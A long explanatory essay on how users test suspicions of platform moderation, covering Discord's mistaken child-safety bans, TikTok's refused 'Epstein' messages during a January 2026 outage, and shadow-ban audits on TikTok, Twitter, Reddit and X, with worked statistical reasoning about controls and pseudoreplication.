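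The grid theory was most wrong about the extent of the problem. Vishnevskiy attributed about 8,000 bans since May to other harmless images, so grids accounted for only about 2.4% of the total. Discord's thread gave a total about 200 higher, perhaps because he rounded 8,200 down to 8,000, but the difference barely changes the percentage. Nobody outside Discord can check this split, but the company had little reason to invent it, since a fault confined to grids would have looked less serious.

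The Verge distinguished between the two groups, but many reports did not. Dellinger wrote that Discord had banned over 8,000 users for images of things like chessboards and Minecraft inventories, and Antipov wrote that the fault affected accounts that had uploaded square grids since May. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, also attributes the bans to confusion over grid-like images.

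LevelUp repeats users' claim that most of the affected accounts had uploaded grids. This may reflect who came forward. People who read Tall Cow's post and remembered sharing a spreadsheet had more reason to reply than people who had lost an account over a holiday photograph. Grids are also so common that some people whose bans had nothing to do with them would have posted one recently.

Discord banned about 200 people over the weekend that started the controversy, or 100 a day, which was not unusually high. The 8,200 bans by early July average about 130 a day if the bug appeared on 1 May, and more if it appeared later that month. The 200 people banned that weekend had posted pictures with an obvious feature in common. Nobody had spotted such a clue among the earlier 8,000, and Discord had shut them out of the place where many of them would have discussed their bans. Some may also have been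 reluctant to say publicly that a company had accused them of sharing child abuse images.

Dellinger writes that the weekend's bans finally got the company's attention. When Discord fixed the bug, it also restored the other 8,000 accounts, so the complaints about grids helped many people whose bans the theory did not explain.

### One image in October 2023

In October 2023, a rumour spread that Discord would ban anyone who posted a particular image. *Sending the Discord banned image cause immidiate bans* (Eliaçık, 2023), an article on the technology site Dataconomy, describes a test in which users uploaded the image from spare accounts and lost the accounts within seconds. Discord didn't email affected users a reason or comment publicly. TechBriefly (2023) published an almost identically worded account of the same experiment on the same day, so it probably doesn't count as an independent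 repetition.

A rumour that one file triggers bans is much easier to test than a rumour about a whole class of images. Anyone who has the file can upload it again, and if their account survives, that is evidence against the rumour. But posting one picture of a chessboard without being banned shows very little about whether a different picture of a chessboard would trigger a ban.

Even so, the 2023 testers did not report a control, such as uploading an ordinary photograph from another spare account of the same age. Discord might close new accounts quickly for other reasons, including suspected spam, but the speed of the bans makes the image the most likely cause.

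Accounts also differ on which image it was. Eliaçık describes a harmless-looking picture of someone eating popcorn on a video call. A commenter in the Tildes discussion remembers that picture as a stand-in that the YouTube channel No Text To Speech used in a video about the bans to avoid showing the real image. According to the commenter, the real image looked innocent but was a frame from a video of child sexual abuse. Eliaçık mentions a similar allegation about the image's origin.

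If the allegation is true, the software's bans were correct in 2023 but mistaken in 2026. Users had much the same evidence in both cases, a picture that looked harmless and a sudden ban. Testing the image with spare accounts could confirm that it triggered bans, but not whether the bans were mistakes, because that depended on where the image came from.

If the allegation is true, anyone who repeated the test may have been distributing abuse material without knowing it. Eliaçık declined to reproduce the image for fear of the consequences, but told readers who wanted to try the test that they could find the image on social media.

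### What a test costs when the penalty is a ban

According to Discord's 2023 article, when its staff confirm that someone has tried to share illegal images, they remove the content, ban the person permanently and send a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, which works with the police. A reviewer should clear a harmless chessboard before any of this happens. But the people caught by the 2026 bug stayed banned after a reviewer had cleared them, and the commenter on Tildes recalls that appeals over the 2023 image received only a vague standard rejection, so someone who tests the system with a harmless image can't be sure that Discord will reverse a wrongful ban.

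Testing would also take many uploads and accounts. If one grid in a hundred triggered a ban, a tester would have to upload about 300 different grids for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ban (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The tester would then need another account to check whether the same picture passed without its grid lines. The YouTube creators found about 900 suspect words on a single test channel. Compiling a similar list on Discord would use up about 900 accounts if each failure led to a ban.

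Spare accounts protect the tester's main account, but they make the results harder to interpret. Discord may ban a new account without friends or history more readily than one that has existed for years. After the first ban, Discord might also recognise the tester's device or internet connection, so the next ban could have nothing to do with the image.

Most people who hear that posting a picture can get them banned will avoid posting it, so a false warning can circulate for a long time before anyone checks it. One Reddit post alleged that Discord was banning users for two years for linking to Nexus Mods, a site that hosts game modifications. PC Gamer found that a handful of users had reported mistaken copyright strikes over such links in August and September 2025, but these were not multi-year bans, and Discord's support staff seem to have dealt with them quickly.

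Users can sometimes identify a trigger without risking more accounts. In an earlier wave of false child-safety bans, users noticed that those banned had replied to, forwarded or reacted to the same announcement, which advertised a new character outfit in the game Marvel Rivals. TechIssuesToday (2025) reports that one of them explained this to Discord's support staff and got the account back, and that Discord later accepted responsibility and offered the affected users three months of its paid subscription. Because everyone had interacted with one identifiable post, comparing experiences was a fairly good substitute for an experiment.

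The most useful evidence about grids would have come from people who had not lost their accounts. The moderators of a large Minecraft server could have counted the members who posted inventory screens over the weekend, then checked how many of them Discord had banned. They could have done the same for members who posted other pictures, as a rough control. Neither count would have required anyone to upload a suspect image.

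Discord can run thousands of chessboard images through its matching software without banning anyone. It could in principle give users a tool that reported matches but imposed no penalty, but offenders could use it to keep altering an abusive image until it passed. Where the system screens for child abuse material, it is therefore safer for users to report the pattern they suspect and for the company to test it.

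## TikTok users test whether the name "Epstein" is blocked

Testing a private message on TikTok is much less risky than testing an image on Discord, because the sender normally loses only a few seconds if the app refuses it. In late January 2026, a rumour spread that TikTok was blocking the name "Epstein" in messages, and people, including staff of the governor of California, checked it by sending the name. A reporter learned far more by also sending the word "test" for comparison.

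On 22 January TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced that a mostly American group of investors had taken over its US business, which saved the app from a nationwide ban. According to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* (2026), the cloud-computing company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each, ByteDance kept 19.9%, and the new company took charge of content moderation in the US. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a longtime supporter of President Trump. Trump's connection to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had troubled his administration for months, so users already had a motive in mind for blocking the name before anything went wrong.

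On 24 January federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a protester, Alex Pretti. Early the next morning, TikTok's US service crashed. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Taking Claims of Anti-Trump Censorship on TikTok Seriously* reports complaints that videos mentioning Trump, Israel, Epstein or ICE (the federal immigration enforcement agency) had no views hours after posting. Gizmodo's *TikTok Swears It Didn’t Ban Sharing the Name ‘Epstein’* describes a law professor whose video criticising the Department of Homeland Security had been "under review" for hours. But many other parts of the app were failing too. Downdetector, which collects outage reports, received more than 500,000 about TikTok between Sunday and Monday.

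Some people also found that they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in a private message. TikTok showed a warning that the message "may be in violation of our Community Guidelines" and had not been sent. Harter, in *'It's time to investigate'*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom reposted a screenshot of this warning and announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring criticism of Trump. His office said on the evening of 26 January that it had "independently confirmed instances" of such censorship. According to Engadget, the office told Politico that it had checked by sending a message containing the word "Epstein", which produced the same kind of warning.

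### What the word "test" added

Neither the screenshot nor the check that the governor's office described included a control. Lawler (2026) provided one in *Tiktok*, The Verge's running news page about the app. He found that TikTok refused many harmless single-word messages, including "test", but delivered a sentence containing "Epstein". The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts amid platform issues* took this as evidence of a bug in the whole messaging system rather than a filter on one name.

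A made-up example shows how much the second word matters. Suppose that either a filter blocks the name or a fault makes TikTok refuse most one-word messages, and that the two explanations seem equally likely at first.

| Result | Probability if TikTok filters the name | Probability if one-word messages are failing |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok refuses "Epstein" | 90% | 80% |
| TikTok refuses "test" | 2% | 80% |

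By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds of a filter by the first probability in its row divided by the second. A refused "Epstein" multiplies them by 90/80, which raises the probability of a filter from 50% to only 53%. A refused "test" then multiplies the odds by 2/80, which lowers the probability to below 3%. Someone who was 80% sure of a filter at the start would end up about 10% sure.

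If the control message, "test", had gone through, the probability of a filter would have risen from 53% to about 85%, and the governor would have had a much better reason to announce a review.

The calculation treats the two results as independent, but a fault that stopped one message from an account would probably stop the next one too. Accounting for this would make a refusal of the message "test" even more likely under a fault and lower the final figure slightly.

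The governor's office also got the warning, which showed that the screenshot was probably genuine and that the problem affected more than one account. But repeating the test with the same word could not show whether the cause was a filter or a fault, because both would have produced the same warning.

In a widely shared post, the X account PopBase claimed that TikTok was filtering the name for users in the US but not in the United Kingdom. This comparison could not distinguish deliberate filtering from a technical fault, because the US service had new owners and was also recovering from a power failure at a US data centre. British users would have had no trouble in either case.

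Lawler's sentence is separate evidence, because TikTok could have had both a fault and a filter. An ordinary filter for the name should also have caught it inside a sentence. TikTok could in theory have blocked only messages containing nothing but the name, but this would be nearly useless as censorship, since anyone could get round it by adding a word.

The same result may explain why other people's tests disagreed. Allyn (2026), in *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages*, reports that some users could send messages with the name and others couldn't, both in NPR's tests and in accounts on social media. A TikTok spokesman said this matched the company's own analysis so far. The results could have varied because some people sent the name alone and others put it in a sentence, or because the service recovered sooner for some accounts than for others. If every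 tester had sent both kinds of message, these explanations would have been easier to tell apart.

Two news outlets disagreed about the rumour. KGTV's *Fact or Fiction*, a fact-check by a San Diego television station, rated it true that TikTok was blocking users from writing "Epstein" in messages. The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok DM blocking word Epstein in US?* (2026) called the claim misleading. KGTV was right that the name could trigger a refusal, since sending it alone did. But most people who heard the claim would have assumed that TikTok was treating the name differently from other words, and Lawler's test is strong evidence against that.

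A more thorough test would have included a dozen other surnames, because "test" differs from "Epstein" in more ways than political sensitivity. Sending the words in random order would have reduced the risk of mistaking a gradual recovery for a difference between words. Repeating the test after TikTok repaired the service would also have helped. If a message containing only "Epstein" had still failed while other surnames went through, that would have been strong evidence of a filter. NOTUS did send a message containing "Epstein" successfully on 27 January, although that message may have contained other words too.

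### Political videos compared with recipes

The complaints about public videos needed a different test, because a creator whose post about ICE gets no views can't tell whether a recipe posted at the same moment would have done better. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven co-authors made this comparison across the whole app in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026).

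The researchers tracked public videos from 1 to 29 January by searching for keywords in each video's description or metadata. Three keywords concerned the events in Minneapolis: "ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good", the name of a woman whom an ICE agent had killed earlier that month. They compared these with two other political keywords, "trump" and "epstein", and two non-political ones, "recipe" and "oscar". The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

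On 25 January, new posts on every topic dropped almost to zero, including posts about recipes and the Oscars. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also fell sharply for political and non-political topics alike, then began to rebound. The researchers did not see political topics fall from 22 January while recipes carried on as usual, as should have happened if the new owners had begun suppressing political videos on a large scale when they took over.

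This fits TikTok's account of an outage, which had independent support. Power cuts were reported across the mid-Atlantic and the South during a severe winter storm from 24 to 26 January. Oracle has three data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, in the middle of the affected area, and later confirmed that one of its data centres had lost power. TikTok said the failure affected tens of thousands of servers.

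TikTok also told creators that a count of zero views could be a display error caused by servers timing out. If the same error was also in the researchers' data, people may have watched more videos during the outage than the figures show. But the error would presumably have affected view counts for recipe videos as well as political ones.

The analysis is good evidence against sudden, large-scale suppression of political videos, but much weaker evidence against small or selective suppression. Guinaudeau and his co-authors point out that TikTok could have removed or demoted a few posts without visibly changing the totals. It could also have suppressed anti-Trump videos while adding pro-Trump videos that contained the same keywords. The researchers followed only seven keywords, so they might have missed suppression of other topics.

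Pretti's death the day before the outage probably made many more people want to post about ICE. If the number of such videos had doubled and TikTok had hidden half of them, the number visible would have stayed the same. Comparing them with recipe videos can't correct for this, because the shooting gave people no reason to post more recipes. A better comparison might be with posts about the same events on another platform, though its users would differ from TikTok's.

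Some people had complained that they saw less politics in their For You feed, the stream of videos that TikTok recommends to each user. The researchers could not test this directly, so they relied on total views and invited readers to donate their own TikTok data. They also had no access to private messages, so their "epstein" figures cover only public videos and neither confirm nor contradict Lawler's test.

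### What TikTok left unexplained

Users had good reason to be suspicious of the message warnings. TikTok refused to send the name and warned that the message might break its rules, which implied that a rule covered the name. TikTok told NPR that it had no such rule and was investigating why some users were having trouble.

TikTok did not mention the warnings about private messages in two statements about the outage. In one, it listed slow loading, timed-out requests, zero views and missing earnings among the problems users might notice. In a later statement, reproduced on The Verge's page, it said TikTok was back to normal and blamed the storm for network and storage problems. The company does not appear to have explained the warnings publicly since.

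One possible explanation is that the messaging software waits for a moderation check to approve each message, and shows a standard warning if the check fails to respond. During an outage, thousands of users could then be told they had broken a rule when no rule applied. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why sentences went through when single words did not. TikTok's engineers could presumably have found the answer in the system's logs.

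Outsiders had no access to those logs. Jacob Ward, a technology journalist, said on PBS News Hour that people outside the company couldn't really know whether they were seeing censorship or a failure that had spread from a data centre. He was too pessimistic about the messages, since Lawler largely answered the question by testing a few words, but he was closer to right about the recommendation algorithm. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had not changed the algorithm since the new investors took over, but Guinaudeau told NPR that nobody outside could verify this. He thought researchers could detect a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content, but would find a subtle one nearly impossible to detect without more data. Even a rough answer would require comparing the reach of political videos over months rather than days.

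Some users had recognised the wider fault without formal analysis. Harter quotes Preston Stewart, who makes videos about war and national security and has 1.3 million followers. Two of his videos disappeared on 26 January and a third got no views. He wrote that people had suggested the problem was targeted, but from what he could see it was "across platform affecting everyone".

A spokesman for California governor Gavin Newsom told NOTUS on 27 January that the governor's office was reviewing what had happened, but the office does not appear to have published any findings. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* argues that the state could not have acted on any findings, because the First Amendment protects a private platform's right to choose what it carries, even if it openly favours one side. It cites the Supreme Court's *Moody* ruling,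 which concerned attempts by Texas and Florida to control how platforms moderate posts.

If that is right, users who want to deter political censorship on TikTok must rely mainly on public pressure. Guinaudeau and his co-authors argue that false accusations weaken this pressure, because a company has less reputation to lose by helping the government if people will accuse it of doing so anyway. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend", after the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake when fakes are common.

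The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the effect, and the January accusations did TikTok some harm. Gizmodo cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of US users deleting the app rose by 150%. But most people stayed. A later Sensor Tower estimate, reported by The Verge, put average daily use in the US at around 95% of its level in the week of 19 to 25 January, and the outage itself may account for some of the loss. The size of the Suspect's Dividend depends on how many more people would have left if someone had proved that TikTok was censoring them, which these figures don't measure.

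## Creators compare view counts to detect hidden demotion

A creator who suspects demotion usually has only a view count that seems too low, with no error message to test. TikTok may have demoted her video, viewers may have found it dull, or a technical fault may have reduced its views, as happened in the January 2026 outage. She can't easily estimate how many views to expect, because most TikTok views come from the For You feed, where a video's success depends only loosely on its creator's follower count.

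Nicholas surveyed US social media users for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, and reported in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* (2022) that nearly one in ten believed a platform had demoted them. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* gives figures of 8.1% for Facebook users, 4.1% for Twitter and 3.2% for TikTok. According to CDT, users most often attributed the demotion to their political views (39%) and their positions on social issues (29%).

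### What users count as proof

CDT (2022) asked people who believed a platform had shadow banned them in the past year what first made them suspect it, and allowed up to two answers. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that the two most common answers were falling engagement, such as fewer likes or comments (44%), and checking from a second account (42%). Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* puts the number of these respondents at 274, which gives a margin of error of about six points, so the order of the two answers could easily be reversed.

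If a creator searches for a post's exact words from a second account and the post doesn't appear, something has probably hidden it. Its absence from a friend's recommendation feed is very weak evidence, because no feed shows every post.

Falling engagement is weaker evidence because view counts vary so much. Among 1,000 creators whose videos are each equally likely to do better or worse than usual, about 31 (1 in 32) would see their next five videos all do worse by chance. Those 31 would have the most reason to join a discussion about shadow bans.

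Some users compare the view counts of similar posts. In interviews by Delmonaco and colleagues (2024), members of marginalised groups treated a gap in views between comparable posts as definitive proof of hidden demotion. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) reports that they also tested one another's suspicions and shared the results, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". This can correct for one person's week of unusually low views, but it often leaves the cause unclear. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that creators who worked together across several platforms still could not remove the uncertainty.

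Reddit is unusual because users can find out whether they have been shadow banned. A shadow ban hides everything a user posts from everyone else, and a bot on the forum r/ShadowBan tells anyone who posts there whether they have one. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such checks by 52,539 users over a decade. Only 3.4% came from users with a shadow ban. When the researchers asked people in 2021 why they had checked, 16% said their posts had received less engagement than they expected.

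Some of the other 96.6% may have checked out of curiosity. Reddit also secretly removes individual posts without banning the account, so a user who noticed a missing post and suspected a shadow ban would count as wrong in these figures, even though Reddit had hidden one of their posts.

### One TikTok dataset, two opposite results

Ibrahim and Girmay tested the common accusation that TikTok demotes one side of a political dispute. They followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement (ICE), Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They chose the accounts before collecting any data by searching for prominent voices on each side, and the accounts ranged from about 2,500 followers to 22 million.

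From 3 to 28 April 2026, a program recorded the public view, like, comment, share and save counts of the accounts' recent videos every hour. This produced 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos. Three language models voted on which videos concerned one of the topics and selected 940. For the main analysis, the researchers assigned each video to the side its account had publicly taken. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

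They then compared the two sides in several ways. In one analysis, they pooled all the hourly readings and treated each as a separate observation. In another, they gave each account a single value, the median of its videos' peak reach. The table shows the p-values, which are the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sides had the same reach.

| What counts as one observation | Trump | Israel/Palestine |
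|---|---|---|
| An hourly reading | Too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| A video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| An account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The account-level analysis shows no difference in reach for anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos, although the pooled readings seem to show conclusively that these videos get less. The 21 usable videos about ICE, from 11 accounts, are too few to support a conclusion either way.

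### Why hourly readings exaggerate the evidence

A video with 10,000 views at noon will have slightly more at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information about how TikTok treats the video's political side. Counting both readings as independent evidence is *pseudoreplication*, and it makes a p-value far too small.

A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of repeated readings is worth:

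effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number of readings per video, and *ρ* is the correlation between readings of the same video. The denominator is called the design effect. Every reading counts in full if *ρ* is 0, but all the readings of a video together count as one if *ρ* is 1.

Suppose 20 potters each post one video. Ten of the videos show flames in a kiln, and the potters suspect that TikTok demotes such videos as dangerous. They record each video's views hourly for 100 hours, giving 2,000 readings. If *ρ* is 0.95, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.95, or about 95, so the 2,000 readings carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. Recording for another 100 hours would double the number of readings but leave the effective sample size at about 21.

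If the potters ignored this, their margin of error would be nearly ten times too small, because the margin depends on the square root of the sample size. A difference of half a standard error would look like nearly five. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least half a standard error about 60% of the time, but the potters would think the odds against a coincidence were about a million to one.

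In the TikTok data, the 940 videos on the three topics had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and readings of the same video had a correlation of 0.98. The design effect was about 180, so the readings gave about as much information as 960 independent videos. That figure is still too high for comparing political sides, because the videos came from a few dozen accounts and each account's videos share its followers, style and posting habits.

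Ibrahim and Girmay also measured how often each method gives a false alarm. They shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real connection between an account's politics and its reach. The account-level test then gave a significant result about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%, while the pooled test gave one 95% of the time.

Pseudoreplication doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers also measured the size of the gap with Cliff's delta, which pairs every account on one side with every account on the other, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the first side has the lower value from the share in which it has the higher one. Zero means no difference, and 1 means the first side is always higher. For Trump, delta was 0.08 between accounts but 0.40 between videos. Repeating observations should make a gap look more certain, but it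 shouldn't make the gap five times as large. The gap probably grew because accounts contributed from one to 164 videos on a topic, so a few prolific accounts could dominate the comparison of videos.

### Differences that have nothing to do with politics

The two sides also differed in ways that could affect their view counts, a problem known as *confounding*. The typical pro-Palestine account had 274,000 followers and the typical pro-Israel account 75,000. In this sample, videos about Israel and Palestine got hardly any more views when their creators had more followers. If two accounts get the same number of views but one has 3.6 times as many followers, the larger account gets only about 28% as many views per follower. By this measure, pro-Palestine accounts would look suppressed even if TikTok treated every video alike.

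The videos also differed in age. At the first reading, the typical pro-Israel video had been collecting views for 128 hours, while the typical pro-Palestine video was less than an hour old. Pro-Palestine accounts posted mostly in Arabic, which limits the potential audience, while pro-Israel accounts posted almost nothing in Arabic. When the researchers compared only English videos, they found no significant difference in reach between the two sides, and the small remaining gap favoured the pro-Palestine accounts.

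An individual creator who compares her videos with someone else's faces the same problems. Dividing views by followers to adjust for audience size makes large accounts look suppressed whenever views grow more slowly than followers.

### What the TikTok study could have missed

A finding of no difference is only useful if the study could have detected one. Ibrahim and Girmay estimate that their test had a 63 to 70% chance of detecting a delta of 0.5 and a 76 to 89% chance of detecting 0.6. At a delta of 0.5, accounts on one side would have greater reach in about three-quarters of the pairs. Their confidence intervals exclude deltas above 0.49 for Trump and 0.51 for Israel and Palestine, so they conclude that neither side's reach was moderately or heavily suppressed.

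"Moderate" here means moderate compared with the very large natural variation between accounts, and a creator might consider a much smaller penalty serious. In a separate analysis, the researchers compared individual videos, adjusting for followers and age. Pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6). The difference was not statistically significant, and it was further from significance under a more careful test for small samples. But if TikTok had halved the views of every anti-Trump video, the resulting two-to-one ratio would fall well inside that interval. The same is true for Israel and Palestine, where the interval was about 0.5 to 5.4.

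The study did find a clear difference in engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and saves per view. Engagement was higher for anti-Trump accounts than pro-Trump accounts in about three-quarters of pairs, and higher for pro-Palestine accounts than pro-Israel accounts in about four-fifths. The gap was large for likes, shares and saves but small for comments. It remained when the researchers kept only English videos, although its statistical significance became borderline under their strictest correction for running many tests at once.

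Ibrahim and Girmay think a more engaged audience explains this pattern better than suppression does, but they acknowledge that high engagement doesn't rule suppression out. Suppression could even cause high engagement, because if TikTok stopped recommending a video to strangers, its remaining viewers would mostly be followers, who are probably more likely to save and share it.

The design also doesn't test some accusations. If TikTok demoted all videos about Palestine, whichever side they took, both sides would lose views and the gap between them might not change. A search for prominent accounts may miss creators who are obscure because they were demoted. Because the main analysis gives each account one value, it can't detect demotion that affects only a few of an account's posts.

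For future audits, the researchers recommend choosing the independent unit first and reporting the effective sample size before any pooled test. Auditors should then account for follower numbers, video age, language and region. They should also commit to their comparisons before seeing the results, publish every comparison, and state how large an effect they could have missed. Committing in advance matters because the choice of analysis can change the result. Of the 24 defensible analyses Ibrahim and Girmay list for their own data, which vary the unit, the outcome and the language, 19 gave a significant result, and the results did not all point in the same direction.

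Creators could follow much of this advice without hourly data. Twenty of them could repeat the beekeepers' coin-toss test by each posting two similar videos, one with a suspect word in its caption, and comparing views instead of removals. Both videos in a pair would come from the same account, so the account's size and language would matter much less. Each pair would count once, however many times its creator checked the views. If the word made no difference, there would be only about a 4% chance that one version, with or without the word, got more views in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. The word should be inconspicuous, since viewers who dislike a subject can reduce a video's reach even if TikTok doesn't demote it.

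### Checking visibility directly on Twitter

Creators can detect some kinds of demotion without comparing view counts. If an account doesn't appear when someone searches for its exact name, unpopularity is not a plausible explanation. The website shadowban.eu, which had closed by 2022, ran such checks on Twitter accounts. In the Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real—and it’s suppressing sex workers*, a writer who also did sex work reported that shadowban.eu had found her account missing from search results and search suggestions. The check was good evidence that her account was restricted, but it couldn't show that her sex work was the reason.

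For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. Their program checked whether Twitter left an account out of search suggestions or search results, or replaced its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. The researchers started from several groups of accounts and followed replies and retweets to other users. Around randomly chosen accounts, 2.34% of users had at least one of these restrictions, compared with 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

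Twitter had blamed bugs for such restrictions. Le Merrer and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation, in which a bug hits every user with the same probability of 2.34%. Such a bug should have affected about 16 of the 703 users around one account, but about 319 were restricted, which is practically impossible under that assumption. Users who had interacted with a restricted account were also nearly four times as likely as average to be restricted themselves.

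This rules out a bug that affects users at random, but bugs can also affect people in clusters. According to Nicholas, Twitter said in 2018 that it used "how other accounts interact with you" and "who follows you" to decide whose content to make less visible. A rule of this kind would produce clusters of restricted users whether it was faulty or worked as Twitter intended.

*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) checked 41,092 US accounts through shadowban.eu in six rounds over a year and found 6.2% restricted at least once. This is higher than the French team's figure partly because repeated checks catch more temporary restrictions. The audit also counted a milder penalty, in which Twitter hid an account's replies until a reader clicked "show more replies".

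Their later article, *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), analyses about 25,000 accounts and concludes that shadow bans were rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadow banned, and verified accounts were less likely. Twitter was also more likely to downgrade replies from accounts that posted offensive tweets or political tweets, whether left-wing or right-wing. These are correlations, and they may not have lasted. A poster on the project, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), reports that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM triggered bans in 2020 but not in 2021.

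Nicholas compares the French estimate that Twitter had restricted about one account in 40 with the survey finding that one US Twitter user in 25 believed they had been restricted. The similar rates don't show that users were good at detecting restrictions, because the two groups may hardly overlap. If users' beliefs were unrelated to whether they had been restricted, only about one user in 1,000 would both be restricted and believe it.

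Neither Twitter team measured how often the recommendation algorithm showed people's tweets. An account could pass every test and still get few views because the algorithm ranked its tweets low, so a clean result from shadowban.eu could not rule out demotion in the feed.

### Demotion that companies denied or did not mention

Platforms have acknowledged that they demote content. According to Inforrm (2022), Facebook and Instagram were the first major platforms to admit, in 2018, that they reduce engagement with "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking the rules. YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar policies. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, considers YouTube and Facebook the most open about demotion.

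*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, that began in November 2023. Software scored each new English-language post for toxicity from 0 to 1. Nextdoor hid posts that scored 0.70 or more from the feeds of 50,000 users, while another 50,000 saw everything. The first group's views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The trial found no significant effect on how often people visited or posted, so someone watching Nextdoor's overall activity from outside would have seen no sign of the filter.

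Other evidence came from leaks. Nicholas describes internal documents, published by The Intercept in 2020, in which TikTok told moderators to keep certain videos out of the For You feed. The reasons included "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles" and backgrounds showing slums. The rules were in use until at least late 2019, and TikTok says it has since retired them. A creator who suspected such a rule at the time would have been right, even if she sounded paranoid. In Europe, courts can also order companies to disclose demotions.

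Some denials depend on a narrow definition. In 2018 Twitter said it did not shadow ban, which it defined as making content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it" (quoted in The Sociable). That definition leaves out tweets that Twitter merely ranked lower or hid from search suggestions, which is what many users meant by the term. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing", two years after Instagram admitted reducing the reach of borderline posts.

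Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls the effect of such statements "black box gaslighting". Because people assume that a company understands its own algorithm better than outsiders do, the company can make users doubt what they know about the algorithm and can weaken credible criticism. On this view, a creator who has correctly noticed that her posts are missing from a hashtag page may decide that she imagined it.

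Cotter's argument is a good reason to give general denials little weight, since a company might issue the same denial whether or not it demotes posts. But the argument doesn't make a fall in views better evidence of demotion. Even on Reddit, which does use shadow bans, most people who checked for one did not have one.

### When a suspicion deserves belief

A creator's suspicion is most credible when someone can see the restriction directly. If several people who are not logged in search for a post's exact words and find similar posts but not that one, the creator is very probably right that the platform has hidden it, though she may be wrong about why.

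Creators who suspect demotion only because of a low view count need data from many accounts, a fair comparison and preferably a documented reason to expect demotion. The claim that X (formerly Twitter) penalises links meets most of this standard. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. In the Ukraine data, tweets with links to other websites typically had about an eighth as many views per follower as tweets without links. In the election data, they had about a quarter as many. The gap was nearly the same whatever the political leaning of the linked source. In 2024, X also began to acknowledge in its terms of service that it reduces the visibility of some content.

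This evidence also has weaknesses. The tests count individual tweets, so very active accounts have too much influence on the results, and people may pay less attention to tweets with links. But a four- to eightfold gap in two separate datasets is hard to dismiss, and it is far larger than the halving that the TikTok study could have missed.

The same paper reports that Donald Trump's tweets typically had about four times as many views per follower as Kamala Harris's. This is much weaker evidence of political favouritism, because it compares only two people, however many tweets they posted. The researchers found no systematic penalty for particular viewpoints or communities.

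A creator who says that X shows her posts to fewer people when they contain links is therefore more credible than one who says X demotes her posts because of her politics. She can also test her claim more easily, by leaving the link out of a random half of a few dozen posts and comparing the views.

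## Banned Meta and Tumblr users pool their cases

A creator who suspects demotion can post again and compare the results, but a banned user has no account to post from, and opening a new one to run a test may break the rule against returning after a ban. That leaves other people's cases as the main evidence. Since mid-2025, thousands of Facebook and Instagram users have described their bans in forums, signed a petition or written to journalists, and tried to work out what their cases have in common.

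### Facebook and Instagram bans in 2025

In June 2025 Facebook suspended many groups for no obvious reason, including some for Pokémon players and mechanical-keyboard enthusiasts. Some had hundreds of thousands of members or more. Meta told Social Media Today that it had resolved "a technical error" that affected some Facebook groups, but did not say what the error was.

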